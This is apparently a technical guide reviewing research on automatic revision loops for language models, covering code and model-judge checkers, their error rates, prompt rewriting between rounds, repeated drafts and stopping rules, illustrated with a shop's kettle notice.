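Models given only the task rarely mentioned that its constraints conflicted. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o went ahead without comment 97.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the conflict in only 45% of cases. The models tended to follow whichever constraint came later. In a loop, the checker would then report the earlier one as violated, and the next draft might satisfy it by breaking the later one. The drafts could alternate this way until the last round.

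The search for conflicts should therefore be a separate step before the first draft, and a person needs to read the result. He et al. tried a prompt that told the model to look for conflicts and flag them to the user for clarification. GPT-4o then flagged 96% of the instructions with a conflict, up from 1%, but also 40% of those without one. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms. A false alarm before the loop starts takes the shop a minute to read and is a much smaller problem than a missed conflict.

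Some constraints are impossible to meet for arithmetic reasons, such as fitting a 90-word legal statement in an 80-word notice. Others are impossible only in combination. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives the example of an essay that must include "solar", "carbon" and "wind" but may not contain the letter "e". If "energy" replaced "wind", no essay could pass, although each constraint would be possible to meet alone. The best evidence that constraints are compatible is a draft that meets them all, whether a person or a model wrote it. Failing to produce one doesn't prove that the constraints conflict, but it is a good reason to reread them before paying for 20 rounds of revision.

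### Choosing a checker for each constraint

| Checker | Cost | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | almost free to run, but someone has to write it | whatever a program can count, match or compare | measures exactly, but sometimes measures the wrong thing |
| Existing tool (compiler, solver, simulator) | little to write, though a simulation can be slow | one well-defined domain | reliable inside the domain; a simulator may simplify reality too much |
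| Trained scorer | cheap per draft, but needs training examples | one quality, such as toxicity or relevance | needs a cutoff; less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Model judge | at least one model call | almost anything a person can put into words | miscounts, overlooks details, can change its verdict between calls |

Code is the better choice wherever it can express the constraint. Su and colleagues tested several checkers, all using GPT-4.1, on 391 outputs that followed their instructions and 429 that did not. Their counts give these error rates:

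| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call for the whole request | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| Judge with an automatically optimised prompt | 9.6% | 44.2% |
| Three model roles that debate the verdict | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| NSVIF with a judge for every constraint | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| NSVIF with code where possible and a judge elsewhere | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The optimised prompt mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Much of code's advantage came from constraints like word counts, which GPT-4.1 tended to estimate instead of counting. The test somewhat favours code, since code can check eight of its ten constraint types. The full NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini it did worse than a single judge call, because the small model assigned constraints to the wrong kind of checker in 508 of 820 cases.

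Constraints on meaning usually need a language model as judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini to check semantic, business and legal constraints. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human annotators was 0.82. Stronger models are better judges. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on RuVerBench, their set of 2,458 human-labelled verdicts, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on met and unmet requirements. The best model scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of programming agents at work, close to the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%.

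The judge's accuracy also depends on how it is called and prompted. When one call covered four or five requirements, every model tested lost accuracy on the programming records, often by more than ten points. A majority vote over three to five calls removed most of the random variation, but voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. A stricter prompt raised one model's score on those records by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2, so a prompt that helps one judge may harm another.

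### Code and judges in training

An earlier study by an overlapping team compares code with judges in a different setting. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, used checkers to train a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In their method, VerIF, code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model called QwQ-32B judges everything else. They then removed parts of the checker and trained again, with these scores on three instruction-following benchmarks:

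| Checks during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge only, programmable constraints unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code only, other constraints unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Leaving constraints unchecked hurt scores more than using the less suitable checker. Checking with code alone lowered the CFBench score below its starting point, probably because code could not check about 78% of the constraints in the training data. Replacing code with the judge lowered scores by only two to three points. The quality of the judge mattered more. The full method scored 84.5 on IFEval, but only 76.9 when the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model.

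These results do not transfer directly to a loop. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so occasional errors may cancel out, but one false acceptance in a loop delivers a wrong draft to the user. The study does give a useful idea of how much computing a checker needs. QwQ-32B needed eight high-end graphics processors and about 180 seconds to judge 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and this judging took up roughly 80% of the training time.

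### Checks for the kettle notice

The shop's request needs both kinds of checker:

| Constraint | Status | Checker | Near miss to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 to 220 words without the heading | required | code | 221 words |
| names the Brightwell kettle | required | code | "Brightwel kettle" |
| gives the capacity | required | code that accepts "1.7-litre", "1.7 litres" and "1.7 L" | "17-litre" |
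| gives the two-year guarantee | required | code that also accepts "2-year" | "full guarantee" |
| gives the price on the sheet | required | code that reads the sheet, then a judge | "£45 off" |
| makes no claim to save energy | required | phrase list, then a judge | "easy on your electricity bill" |
| adds no facts missing from the sheet | implied, required | judge with the sheet in its prompt | "boils in two minutes" |
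| has a friendly tone | required | judge | "Customers are advised that…" |
| lists the colours | preferred | code | one colour missing |

A single constraint, such as the ban on this claim, may need two checks. A search for "saves energy" and similar phrases takes very little compute, but it misses the remark about the electricity bill. It would also reject "there is no energy-saving mode", which makes no such claim. That false rejection is tolerable because the generator can easily rephrase the sentence. If a draft contains no listed phrase, the judge checks only whether the notice states or implies that the kettle uses less energy than other kettles.

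Running the code checks first saves judge calls on drafts that have already failed. But it makes the violation report incomplete, since a cold tone won't be reported until the word count is right. For a short notice, running every check in every round is probably worth the money.

### Testing the checks on known drafts

Before trusting these checks, the builder should run them on drafts whose correct verdicts are known. A good draft with one deliberate fault makes a useful test, and the near misses in the table are more informative than obvious failures. Changing the request can be easier than changing the draft. Su and colleagues kept outputs that followed their instructions and changed the instructions until the outputs no longer followed them. The test set should also include real drafts from the generator, because their faults may differ from invented ones.

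Formatting causes many avoidable false rejections. The checkers in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* remove bold, italic and heading marks before testing individual characters. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes similar rules, such as ignoring capital letters in headings and accepting any list marker, which came from a pilot audit that changed 8.0% of the verdicts. Human reviewers later supplied about 500 labels for 19 checkers. Eighteen of the checkers matched all their labels, and the other matched 80%. The audit also exposed a bug in one of the programs.

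Perfect agreement on a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a checker falsely accepts a share e of bad drafts. The chance that it correctly rejects all n bad drafts in a test is (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of e or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

For e = 5%, the builder needs 59 bad drafts and no false acceptances. If the checker accepts one of them, the builder needs 93 drafts to support the same conclusion. For e = 1%, the builder needs 299 drafts and no false acceptances. The drafts have to vary, because 59 versions of the same fault amount to one test. If the 500 labels in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* were spread evenly, each checker had about 26, and 26 correct verdicts out of 26 are compatible with an error rate of 11%.

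Measuring an error rate takes more drafts than setting an upper limit on it. Measuring a false acceptance rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 bad drafts. NSVIF's 23 false acceptances among 429 bad outputs give a 95% interval of roughly 3.6% to 7.9%. The same calculations apply to false rejections, with good drafts in place of bad ones.

Precision depends on the generator as well as the checker. If a share p of the drafts is good, a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate, then

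precision = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

NSVIF's precision was 94% on a test set in which 48% of the outputs were good. If only 10% were good and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 66%, so about a third of the accepted outputs would be wrong. People tend to use revision loops on requests where the first draft usually fails, so the precision they get may be closer to 66%.

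Labels for tone and similar qualities are uncertain. Two independent groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of the requirements in RuVerBench, even though Peng and colleagues had already removed the ambiguous ones. Two people should therefore label each test draft for the kettle notice, and if they often disagree about friendliness, the shop needs to define it better.

Reading the individual errors is as useful as counting them. All 23 of NSVIF's false acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the output while copying it into the checker, and the altered version met the constraints. A better judge would still receive the altered text, so the fix is a few lines of ordinary code that pass the original to the checker.

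### When the generator writes the checker

Language models can write simple checks well. Peng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to write VerIF's code for checking length, format and keywords, and found almost no errors when they reviewed it by hand. The greater danger is code that runs correctly but tests the wrong thing. In Su and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o missed part of an instruction to ignore certain lines when counting words, so its program counted them. GPT-4o-mini checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

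If the same model writes both the draft and the checker, one misreading can affect both. Suppose a model writing a notice about a kettle takes the instruction "don't say that it saves energy" as a ban on those exact words. It writes that the kettle is easy on the electricity bill, then writes a checker that searches only for "saves energy". The notice passes in the first round even though it breaks the constraint.

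Tests from the same model may not reveal the mistake either. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model write one checking function per constraint. They kept a function if it ran and got more than 80% of six model-written test cases right, that is, at least five. This test is lenient, because even if all six cases are correct, a function that errs on 20% of cases has about a 66% chance of passing (0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2), and the model writes another function whenever one fails. For the kettle, the model would probably offer "saves energy" as an example of a bad draft, and the faulty function would get all six cases right. A few labelled examples from the shop would help, unlike more tests of the same kind.

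### Learning checks from labelled drafts

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, use such labels to build the checker itself. Their method starts from outputs that someone has already marked as correct or wrong, and searches for a small set of Python functions that reproduces the marks:

1. A language model sees labelled examples and writes up to three sets of functions. By default, a set accepts an output only if all its functions do.
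2. The program runs each set on all the labelled outputs and calculates its F1.
3. It picks one set to improve. The choice favours a high F1, few functions and sets that it has seldom tried, with a bonus for sets that get more than half of both the correct and the wrong outputs right.
4. A model call reviews up to ten false acceptances and ten false rejections and diagnoses their causes. A second call writes up to three revised sets.
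5. After 20 such steps, the program returns the set with the highest F1 and prefers fewer functions in a tie.

The final sets contained one to six functions. The table gives the highest-scoring set for each benchmark, followed by the accuracy of GPT-4.1 with and without access to those functions as tools:

| Benchmark | Labelled outputs | F1, first set | F1, final set | F1, final set on another generator | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with the functions |
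|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 60 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 182 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench (multi-step function calls) | 240 | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 300 | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 34.7% | 51.7% |

The search clearly improved on the first attempt, but some first attempts were very poor. On AIME, the first sets from three of the five models scored 38.8. A checker that rejected every answer would get the same score if F1 is averaged over correct and wrong outputs, as it appears to be.

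The final scores are also optimistic, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best of 27 search settings, measured on the same labelled outputs that guided the search. Their transfer test used answers from a different generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but kept the same tasks. Reusing the tasks matters most for IFBench, where the winning functions consist largely of patterns that recognise particular phrasings in the instructions. The scores don't measure how well those functions would handle requests worded differently.

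Some of the checks are written in Python but still depend on a language model, which extracts the information that the functions read. Its mistakes carry over into their verdicts. The best AIME set compares the final answer with a "reference answer", which an ordinary user would not have. If the extracting model worked out that answer itself, the function is effectively a model judge.

The accuracy gain on IFBench is encouraging, at 51 more correct outputs out of 300, while the gain on AIME is four problems. The experiment had no control in which GPT-4.1 revised its draft without the functions, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt. A shop with a few hundred labelled notices could still try the method if it kept some of them out of the search and used those to estimate the error rates.

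## Rewriting the prompt after a failed check

When a draft fails, the simplest next prompt contains the request, the draft and the violation report. Some generators correct almost everything from such a prompt, while others return the same faulty text round after round, even when the report is complete and correct. The builder can change the prompt in several ways, some supported by much better evidence than others.

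### What can change between rounds

| Change | When to try it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More detail in the violation report | the generator edits the wrong part | the checker has to locate the fault as well as detect it |
| New wording for a constraint | the same constraint keeps failing | the new wording may change the meaning |
| A solved example | the format or conventions are wrong | the generator may copy the example |
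| Less of the earlier dialogue | drafts repeat | the generator no longer sees what it has tried |
| Higher temperature | drafts repeat word for word | more random errors |
| A fresh start | the draft is unreadable or not worth saving | the correct parts are lost too |

A more informative report of the failure is usually the first thing to try, especially with a small model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models had to improve responses that contained deliberate faults. Feedback raised a large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

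Examples need more care because models can copy unwanted details from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave small models a short example of the expected reply format. An early version showed a two-turn exchange, and the models copied its speaker label into their replies, which the program then rejected. Wei and colleagues suspected similar copying when examples lowered scores in their graph study.

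### Rewording the constraints

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, rewrite the list of constraints and leave the task description alone. Their generator never sees its failed draft. It starts again each round from a reworded list, in a workflow with five components, which they call agents:

1. The generator writes three responses to the current prompt.
2. A model judge scores each response on each constraint from 0 to 10, and the program averages the scores.
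3. A translator puts the scores into words and notes which ones rose or fell.
4. A planner proposes three alternative edits. Each can rephrase a constraint, split it, merge several or change their order.
5. An editor makes the changes, and the loop returns to step 1.

The loop stops at a perfect score, after five rounds, or after two rounds without improvement. It returns the highest-scoring list, or the original if no edit helped.

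Purpura and colleagues tested the workflow on 500 instructions. Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B averaged 82.6% and 81.9% compliance without an explicit list of constraints. Adding the list raised compliance to 91.5% and 91.6%, and the loop then added about 5 points for each model. So about two thirds of the total gain came from adding the list to the first prompt, which requires only a single call.

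Some of the remaining gain may be luck. The generator ran at a temperature of 0.9, so its scores varied from run to run, and the workflow kept the highest. When the planner proposed one edit per round instead of three, the share of prompts that improved fell from 41% to 26% for Mixtral. More edits may have produced better wording, but they also gave the workflow more chances at a high score. Rerunning the original list the same number of times would have separated the two effects.

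The study offers weak evidence for its further claim that the scores are crucial for choosing edits. Removing them lowered the share of improved prompts by 3 percentage points for Mixtral and 0.7 for Llama, or about 15 and 4 prompts out of 500.

One edit changed a demand for "interesting" names for a video channel to "creative, unique, and memorable" ones, which gives the generator more detailed criteria. Another prompt asked for "odd-numbered sentences" with the longest one at the exact midpoint. The user probably wanted an odd number of sentences, since only then is there a middle one. The editor instead asked for sentences numbered with odd integers, starting from 1, yet the compliance score rose by 0.37.

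The judge used the original questions throughout, which stopped the workflow from making the test easier. Any loop that rewords constraints should do the same. But fixed questions don't help if the judge also misinterprets them. This judge agreed with two human annotators 81% and 79% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 96% of the time.

### Correcting an image through its prompt

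*CRAFT* (Kovalev, Kuvshinov et al., 2025) applies the same idea to pictures. A language model turns the request into yes/no questions, ordered so that "Is there a cat?" comes before "Is the cat red?". It also rewrites the request in a style that suits image generators. After each image, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that can read images, answers the questions and gives a reason for every "no". A language model then edits the prompt to address those failures. The program keeps the image with the most "yes" answers and stops when every answer is "yes" or the budget runs out.

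The main experiments allowed two images per request. The table shows the share of "yes" answers on DSG-1K, a standard set of image requests, and the cost of a 2048 × 2048 image:

| Image model | One image | CRAFT | Cost, one image | Cost, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 78% | 86% | $0.013 | $0.029 |
| FLUX-Dev | 77% | 87% | $0.105 | $0.212 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 87.5% | 91.5% | $0.021 | $0.044 |
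| FLUX-2 Pro | 88% | 92.5% | $0.075 | $0.152 |
| Qwen-Image, with two further rounds of image editing | 86.4% | 94.6% | not reported | not reported |

Checking and rewriting cost about a quarter of a cent per request, so nearly all the extra expense is the second image. The loop also improved lettering, mainly in weaker models. The share of phrases that came out exactly right rose by 13 points for FLUX-Schnell and by 0.25 points for FLUX-2 Pro, which already rendered text almost perfectly.

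These figures probably overstate the value of the feedback. GPT-5-nano both guided the loop and scored the results, and the baseline was a single image, not the better of two. The initial rewrite also happens before any check. Kovalev and colleagues found that the first iteration brought most of the improvement, and by their cost formula an iteration is one generated image. If they counted the same way in that experiment, most of the improvement came before the loop had any failure to correct. However, a panel of 20 people who work with AI-generated content also preferred CRAFT's images, so the improvement is not just a result of using GPT-5-nano as the scorer.

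### Repairing the prompt for one hard question

Rewriting every prompt is wasteful if most first answers are correct. *ProRefine* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts its loop only when a judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rejects the first answer. The generator, a smaller model, then writes a new answer ten tokens at a time, for up to 25 steps. After each step, the same Llama model comments on the partial answer and rewrites the prompt.

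To measure how much the judge matters, Pandita and colleagues also ran the loop on every question without a judge, and with a perfect checker that knew the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, accuracy was:

| Dataset | Single call | Loop on every question | Model judge | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 73% | 77% | 89% | 94% |
| Word sorting | 50% | 68% | 71% | 86% |
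| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.9% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 85.4% | 87.7% | 89.3% | 93.8% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 58.6% | 39.8% | 60.6% | 65.7% |

On AQuA-RAT, the loop without a judge lost almost 19 points, presumably because it changed many correct answers to wrong ones. The judge prevented this by leaving most of those correct answers unchanged.

AQuA-RAT questions have five options, so replacing each answer the perfect checker rejected with a random option would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the loop achieved. The gains on the other datasets are more convincing. But the feedback came from a model almost nine times the size of the generator, so those gains don't show that the small model could have exceeded its own ceiling unaided.

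### When the checker is always right

In all three methods a language model does the checking, so it is hard to tell whether a failed revision is due to a poor report or a generator that misused a good one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed the first possibility. Their checkers are programs that report every remaining violation after each round, and the same programs decide whether a draft succeeds. The study has 480 requests in each of three families:

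- Exact-length requests specify the number of words, from 10 to 500, and three to five words or phrases that must appear.
- Lexical requests specify words that must appear anywhere, at a certain position or at the end of a certain sentence. Most also fix the number of words or sentences.
- Compositional requests fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

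The targets come from texts that people wrote, so impossible requests are unlikely to explain the failures. Each of 19 models wrote a first draft and made up to eight revisions, with all earlier drafts and reports still in the conversation. The table gives the percentage of requests solved by the first draft (round 0) and by round 8 for ten of the models:

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
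|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 57.9 → 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 52.9 → 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 51.6 → 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 36.0 → 75.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8 → 68.5 | 46.7 → 58.8 | 85.8 → 99.8 | 45.4 → 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 25.1 → 72.6 |
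| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 47.4 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 33.5 → 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 → 29.6 | 27.9 → 34.2 | 61.0 → 74.2 | 29.8 → 46.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 16.3 → 17.4 |

The gain over a single prompt is largest for exact length, where no model solved more than 7.3% of requests at the first attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99.6%, which can't be explained by choosing from several drafts alone. Nine independent drafts with a success rate of 5.2% would include a correct one at most 38% of the time. Round 0 tested only one prompt, though, and a different one, such as a prompt that told the model to number its words, might have done better.

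Model size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, averaged 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, averaged 56.0%. Most of that gap comes from the exact-length requests. Jiang, Liu and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered those models' scores.

The prompt's format also affected the success rate. On 60 exact-length requests, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 65% to 83% of the time, depending on how the prompt laid out the feedback. In a separate test on all 480 requests, its success rate fell from 79% to 48% when the conversation used plain text instead of the chat format the model was trained on. A developer who sees poor revisions should therefore check the formatting before replacing the model.

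### A length correction with numbers

Suppose the shop's kettle notice must have exactly 120 words. The error d is the draft's word count minus 120, so the report gives −d as the required change. If the generator actually changes the length by a words, the next error is d + a.

| Round | Words | Error | Requested change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | +14 | −14 | −9 |
| 1 | 125 | +5 | −5 | −7 |
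| 2 | 118 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | none | none |

The generator first cuts too little, then too much, and then reaches the target length. It must also keep the required phrases. If the second cut had removed "two-year guarantee", the generator would have had to restore it in the final draft without exceeding 120 words.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and asked them to lengthen or shorten each one by 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. For each model, they plotted a response curve of the median actual change against the requested change. If a model always made exactly the requested change, its curve would be a straight line on which the two are equal. The curves were reproducible, as those from 24 texts closely matched those from 48 others.

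Llama 3.1 8B changed its word count in the requested direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of all cases. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. A model like that would probably leave the kettle notice at 125 words for the rest of the run. Larger Qwen3 models did not consistently come closer to the requested change. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little.

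Qwen3 8B apparently does encode the request. Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to write, and the classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short in 88% of cases. They caution that the model does not necessarily use the information a classifier can read.

A good response curve does not guarantee success either. Gemma 2 9B's curve is close to the ideal line, yet the model solved only 29.6% of exact-length requests. Individual edits can miss by several words even when the median looks right, and exact-length requests allow no error. The curves also had limited value for predicting edits in full runs. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average prediction error from 17.5 to 15.5 words, but for six of the nine models tested, predicting no change would have been more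 accurate than using the model's own curve.

### The same draft in different hands

Llama 3.1 8B might have done well because it started from better drafts. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues took 240 exact-length requests and gave identical first drafts to Llama and to another model. Starting from its own drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time within eight revisions. The table gives the other success rates:

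| Other model | It revises Llama's draft | Llama revises its draft | It revises its own draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1% | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.8% | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 12.9% | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama's lead ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 points, so better first drafts do not explain it. Llama did slightly better revising the other models' drafts than its own, although those differences could be chance. The best model for writing a first draft may therefore not be the best for revising it, and a loop can use a different model for each.

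### Repeated drafts

Most failed runs contained at least one draft that was identical, character for character, to an earlier one:

| Family | Failed runs | With a repeated draft | Ending in three identical drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| Compositional | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% |

Other runs ended in a cycle, such as alternating between two drafts. The experiment's settings probably encouraged exact repeats, because the twelve models the researchers ran themselves used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

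A run is less likely to succeed when the model repeats earlier drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied exact-length runs that were still unsolved after four revisions. After adjusting for the remaining error, the model and other differences, they estimated that the odds of later success were about 95% lower at the highest possible level of repetition than with none. This is a correlation, and repetition may only indicate that the model cannot handle the request. It is still a useful signal, because a program can compare drafts with very little computation and change the prompt as soon as one recurs.

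Allowing more revisions rarely helps. Of 144 failed runs extended to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Removing the earlier dialogue

Models may repeat a failed output because the conversation already contains it. Gumaan tested this on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that were calling software tools. With four possible calls to choose from, the average probability of repeating a failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% once the call and its error message were in the conversation. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying text from the conversation, regardless of the feedback on it. More detailed error messages made almost no difference.

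Jiang, Liu and colleagues tried removing earlier dialogue from exact-length runs that had begun to repeat. They continued each run twice from the same draft and violation report, once with the full conversation and once without the earlier rounds. Removing the earlier rounds raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. The Llama increase is borderline evidence, since it amounts to 9 extra successes in 83 runs.

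On the other two families, the effect of removing the dialogue depended on the model and the task. Across nine combinations, it changed the chance of a new draft by −61 to +36 points. Final success changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of the nine, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

The negative results are partly mechanical. If the first revision is identical to the first draft, the two violation reports are identical too, so deleting the earlier round recreates exactly the prompt that produced the repeat. This happened in 209 runs, and in 199 of them the model wrote the same text again. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues excluded these cases for Qwen3 14B on sentence-length tasks, the effect on new drafts changed from −32 to +13 points.

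In Gumaan's test of one small model on 24 tasks, 31% of failed calls were exact repeats when the conversation kept every attempt. Deleting the failed attempts raised this to 80%, because greedy decoding gives the same answer when the prompt is unchanged. Replacing each failed call with a short description of what went wrong lowered it to 16%, but the model solved fewer tasks with the descriptions (33%) than with the full conversation (42%). Larger models in Gumaan's sample copied less, and it is unclear how much of this applies to the models people use for serious work.

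The case for a completely fresh start rests partly on a calculation. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models software repair tasks in which the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.761 and a retry with the failed attempt still in view succeeds with probability 0.113. For three attempts, this gives

- with the failure in view: 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² ≈ 81%
- with a clean start each time: 1 − 0.239³ ≈ 99%

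As with checked resampling, the second figure holds only if all tasks are equally hard. A small experiment in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) found no benefit from a fresh context. The fresh context changed how attempts failed, but successes went from one in 20 attempts to none in 20.

A reasonable policy is to keep the full conversation while drafts are improving. If a draft recurs, the builder can drop the older rounds but keep the current draft and report. If this recreates an earlier prompt, the builder also has to change the wording or the temperature.

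### Wrong answers that survive good critiques

Word counts are easy to report exactly, but a critique of a solution to a reasoning problem has to explain the mistake without giving away the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write such critiques, giving it the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in a critique. Five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, were tested on nine tasks with up to ten rounds.

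Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the accuracy a model would reach if it acted on every sound critique. On AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points short. Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed critiques, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong.

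Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made on four of the tasks, with and without extended thinking. It labelled 63% to 100% of them "feedback resistance", meaning that the critique was good but the model failed to use it. This category covers both a model that repeats its answer despite the critique and one that tries to apply the critique but cannot do the mathematics. Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence of the first problem. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

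Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. Filtering out failed answers worked better. The generator wrote 25 answers per round, and the program discarded any that had already failed, then picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose on all kinds of task but stayed below the target. This filter is easy to add to a loop with a reliable checker, because the checker has already identified the failed answers.

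The researchers also tried to find out why some errors persisted, but neither the model's confidence in its first answer, nor its likely familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which ones would. Different models got stuck on different questions.

### How far newer models have moved

Later results are much better, at least when the feedback names the missing requirement. In *RefineBench* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten items. When the feedback listed the failed items, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. This feedback may have been easier to use than the critiques in *Feedback Friction*, because Lee and colleagues based most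 checklists on reference answers, and some items may reveal part of the solution.

Without feedback, GPT-5 reached 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.3%, and repeated attempts barely raised these scores. Large models could therefore repair most faults once someone pointed them out, but rarely found them on their own.

In tests by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 acted on exact feedback almost every time, averaging 99%. Two other 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7 Plus, did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, so a newer model does not necessarily revise well.

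Training may explain some of these differences. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model on conversations with a teacher that had private information about the problem. The model became better at using feedback in later turns, and the improvement carried over to programming tasks, where the teacher's private information was a set of unit tests. Training on single answers barely helped on the programming tasks.

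## When to stop, and drafts that satisfy only the checker

Even a generator that uses feedback well can spoil a good draft if the loop keeps asking for changes. The builder therefore has to decide when the loop stops and which draft it returns. Most loops use one of these rules, or a mixture:

| Rule | Draft returned | Works well when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first pass | the first accepted draft | the checker rarely accepts wrong drafts | one false acceptance ends the loop |
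| Fixed number of revisions | the last draft | revisions rarely break anything | the generator also revises correct drafts |
| Keep the best so far | the highest-scoring draft | the score reflects what the user wants | a flaw in the score decides the winner |

If the checker is sound, it is safe to stop at the first draft that passes, because another revision could only match that draft or break it. A noisy checker can accept a wrong draft, which then becomes the final output, as happened to Shinn and colleagues on MBPP. It can also reject a correct draft and send it back to the generator, which may break it.

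It makes most sense to stop at the first draft that passes the check, with a fixed number of revisions as an upper limit. In the graph study, the gains levelled off after about five rounds. A repeated draft is a reason to intervene before the limit. Keeping the highest-scoring draft protects against bad revisions if the score is an exact count of constraints met, but with a noisy judge, the highest score may be partly luck.

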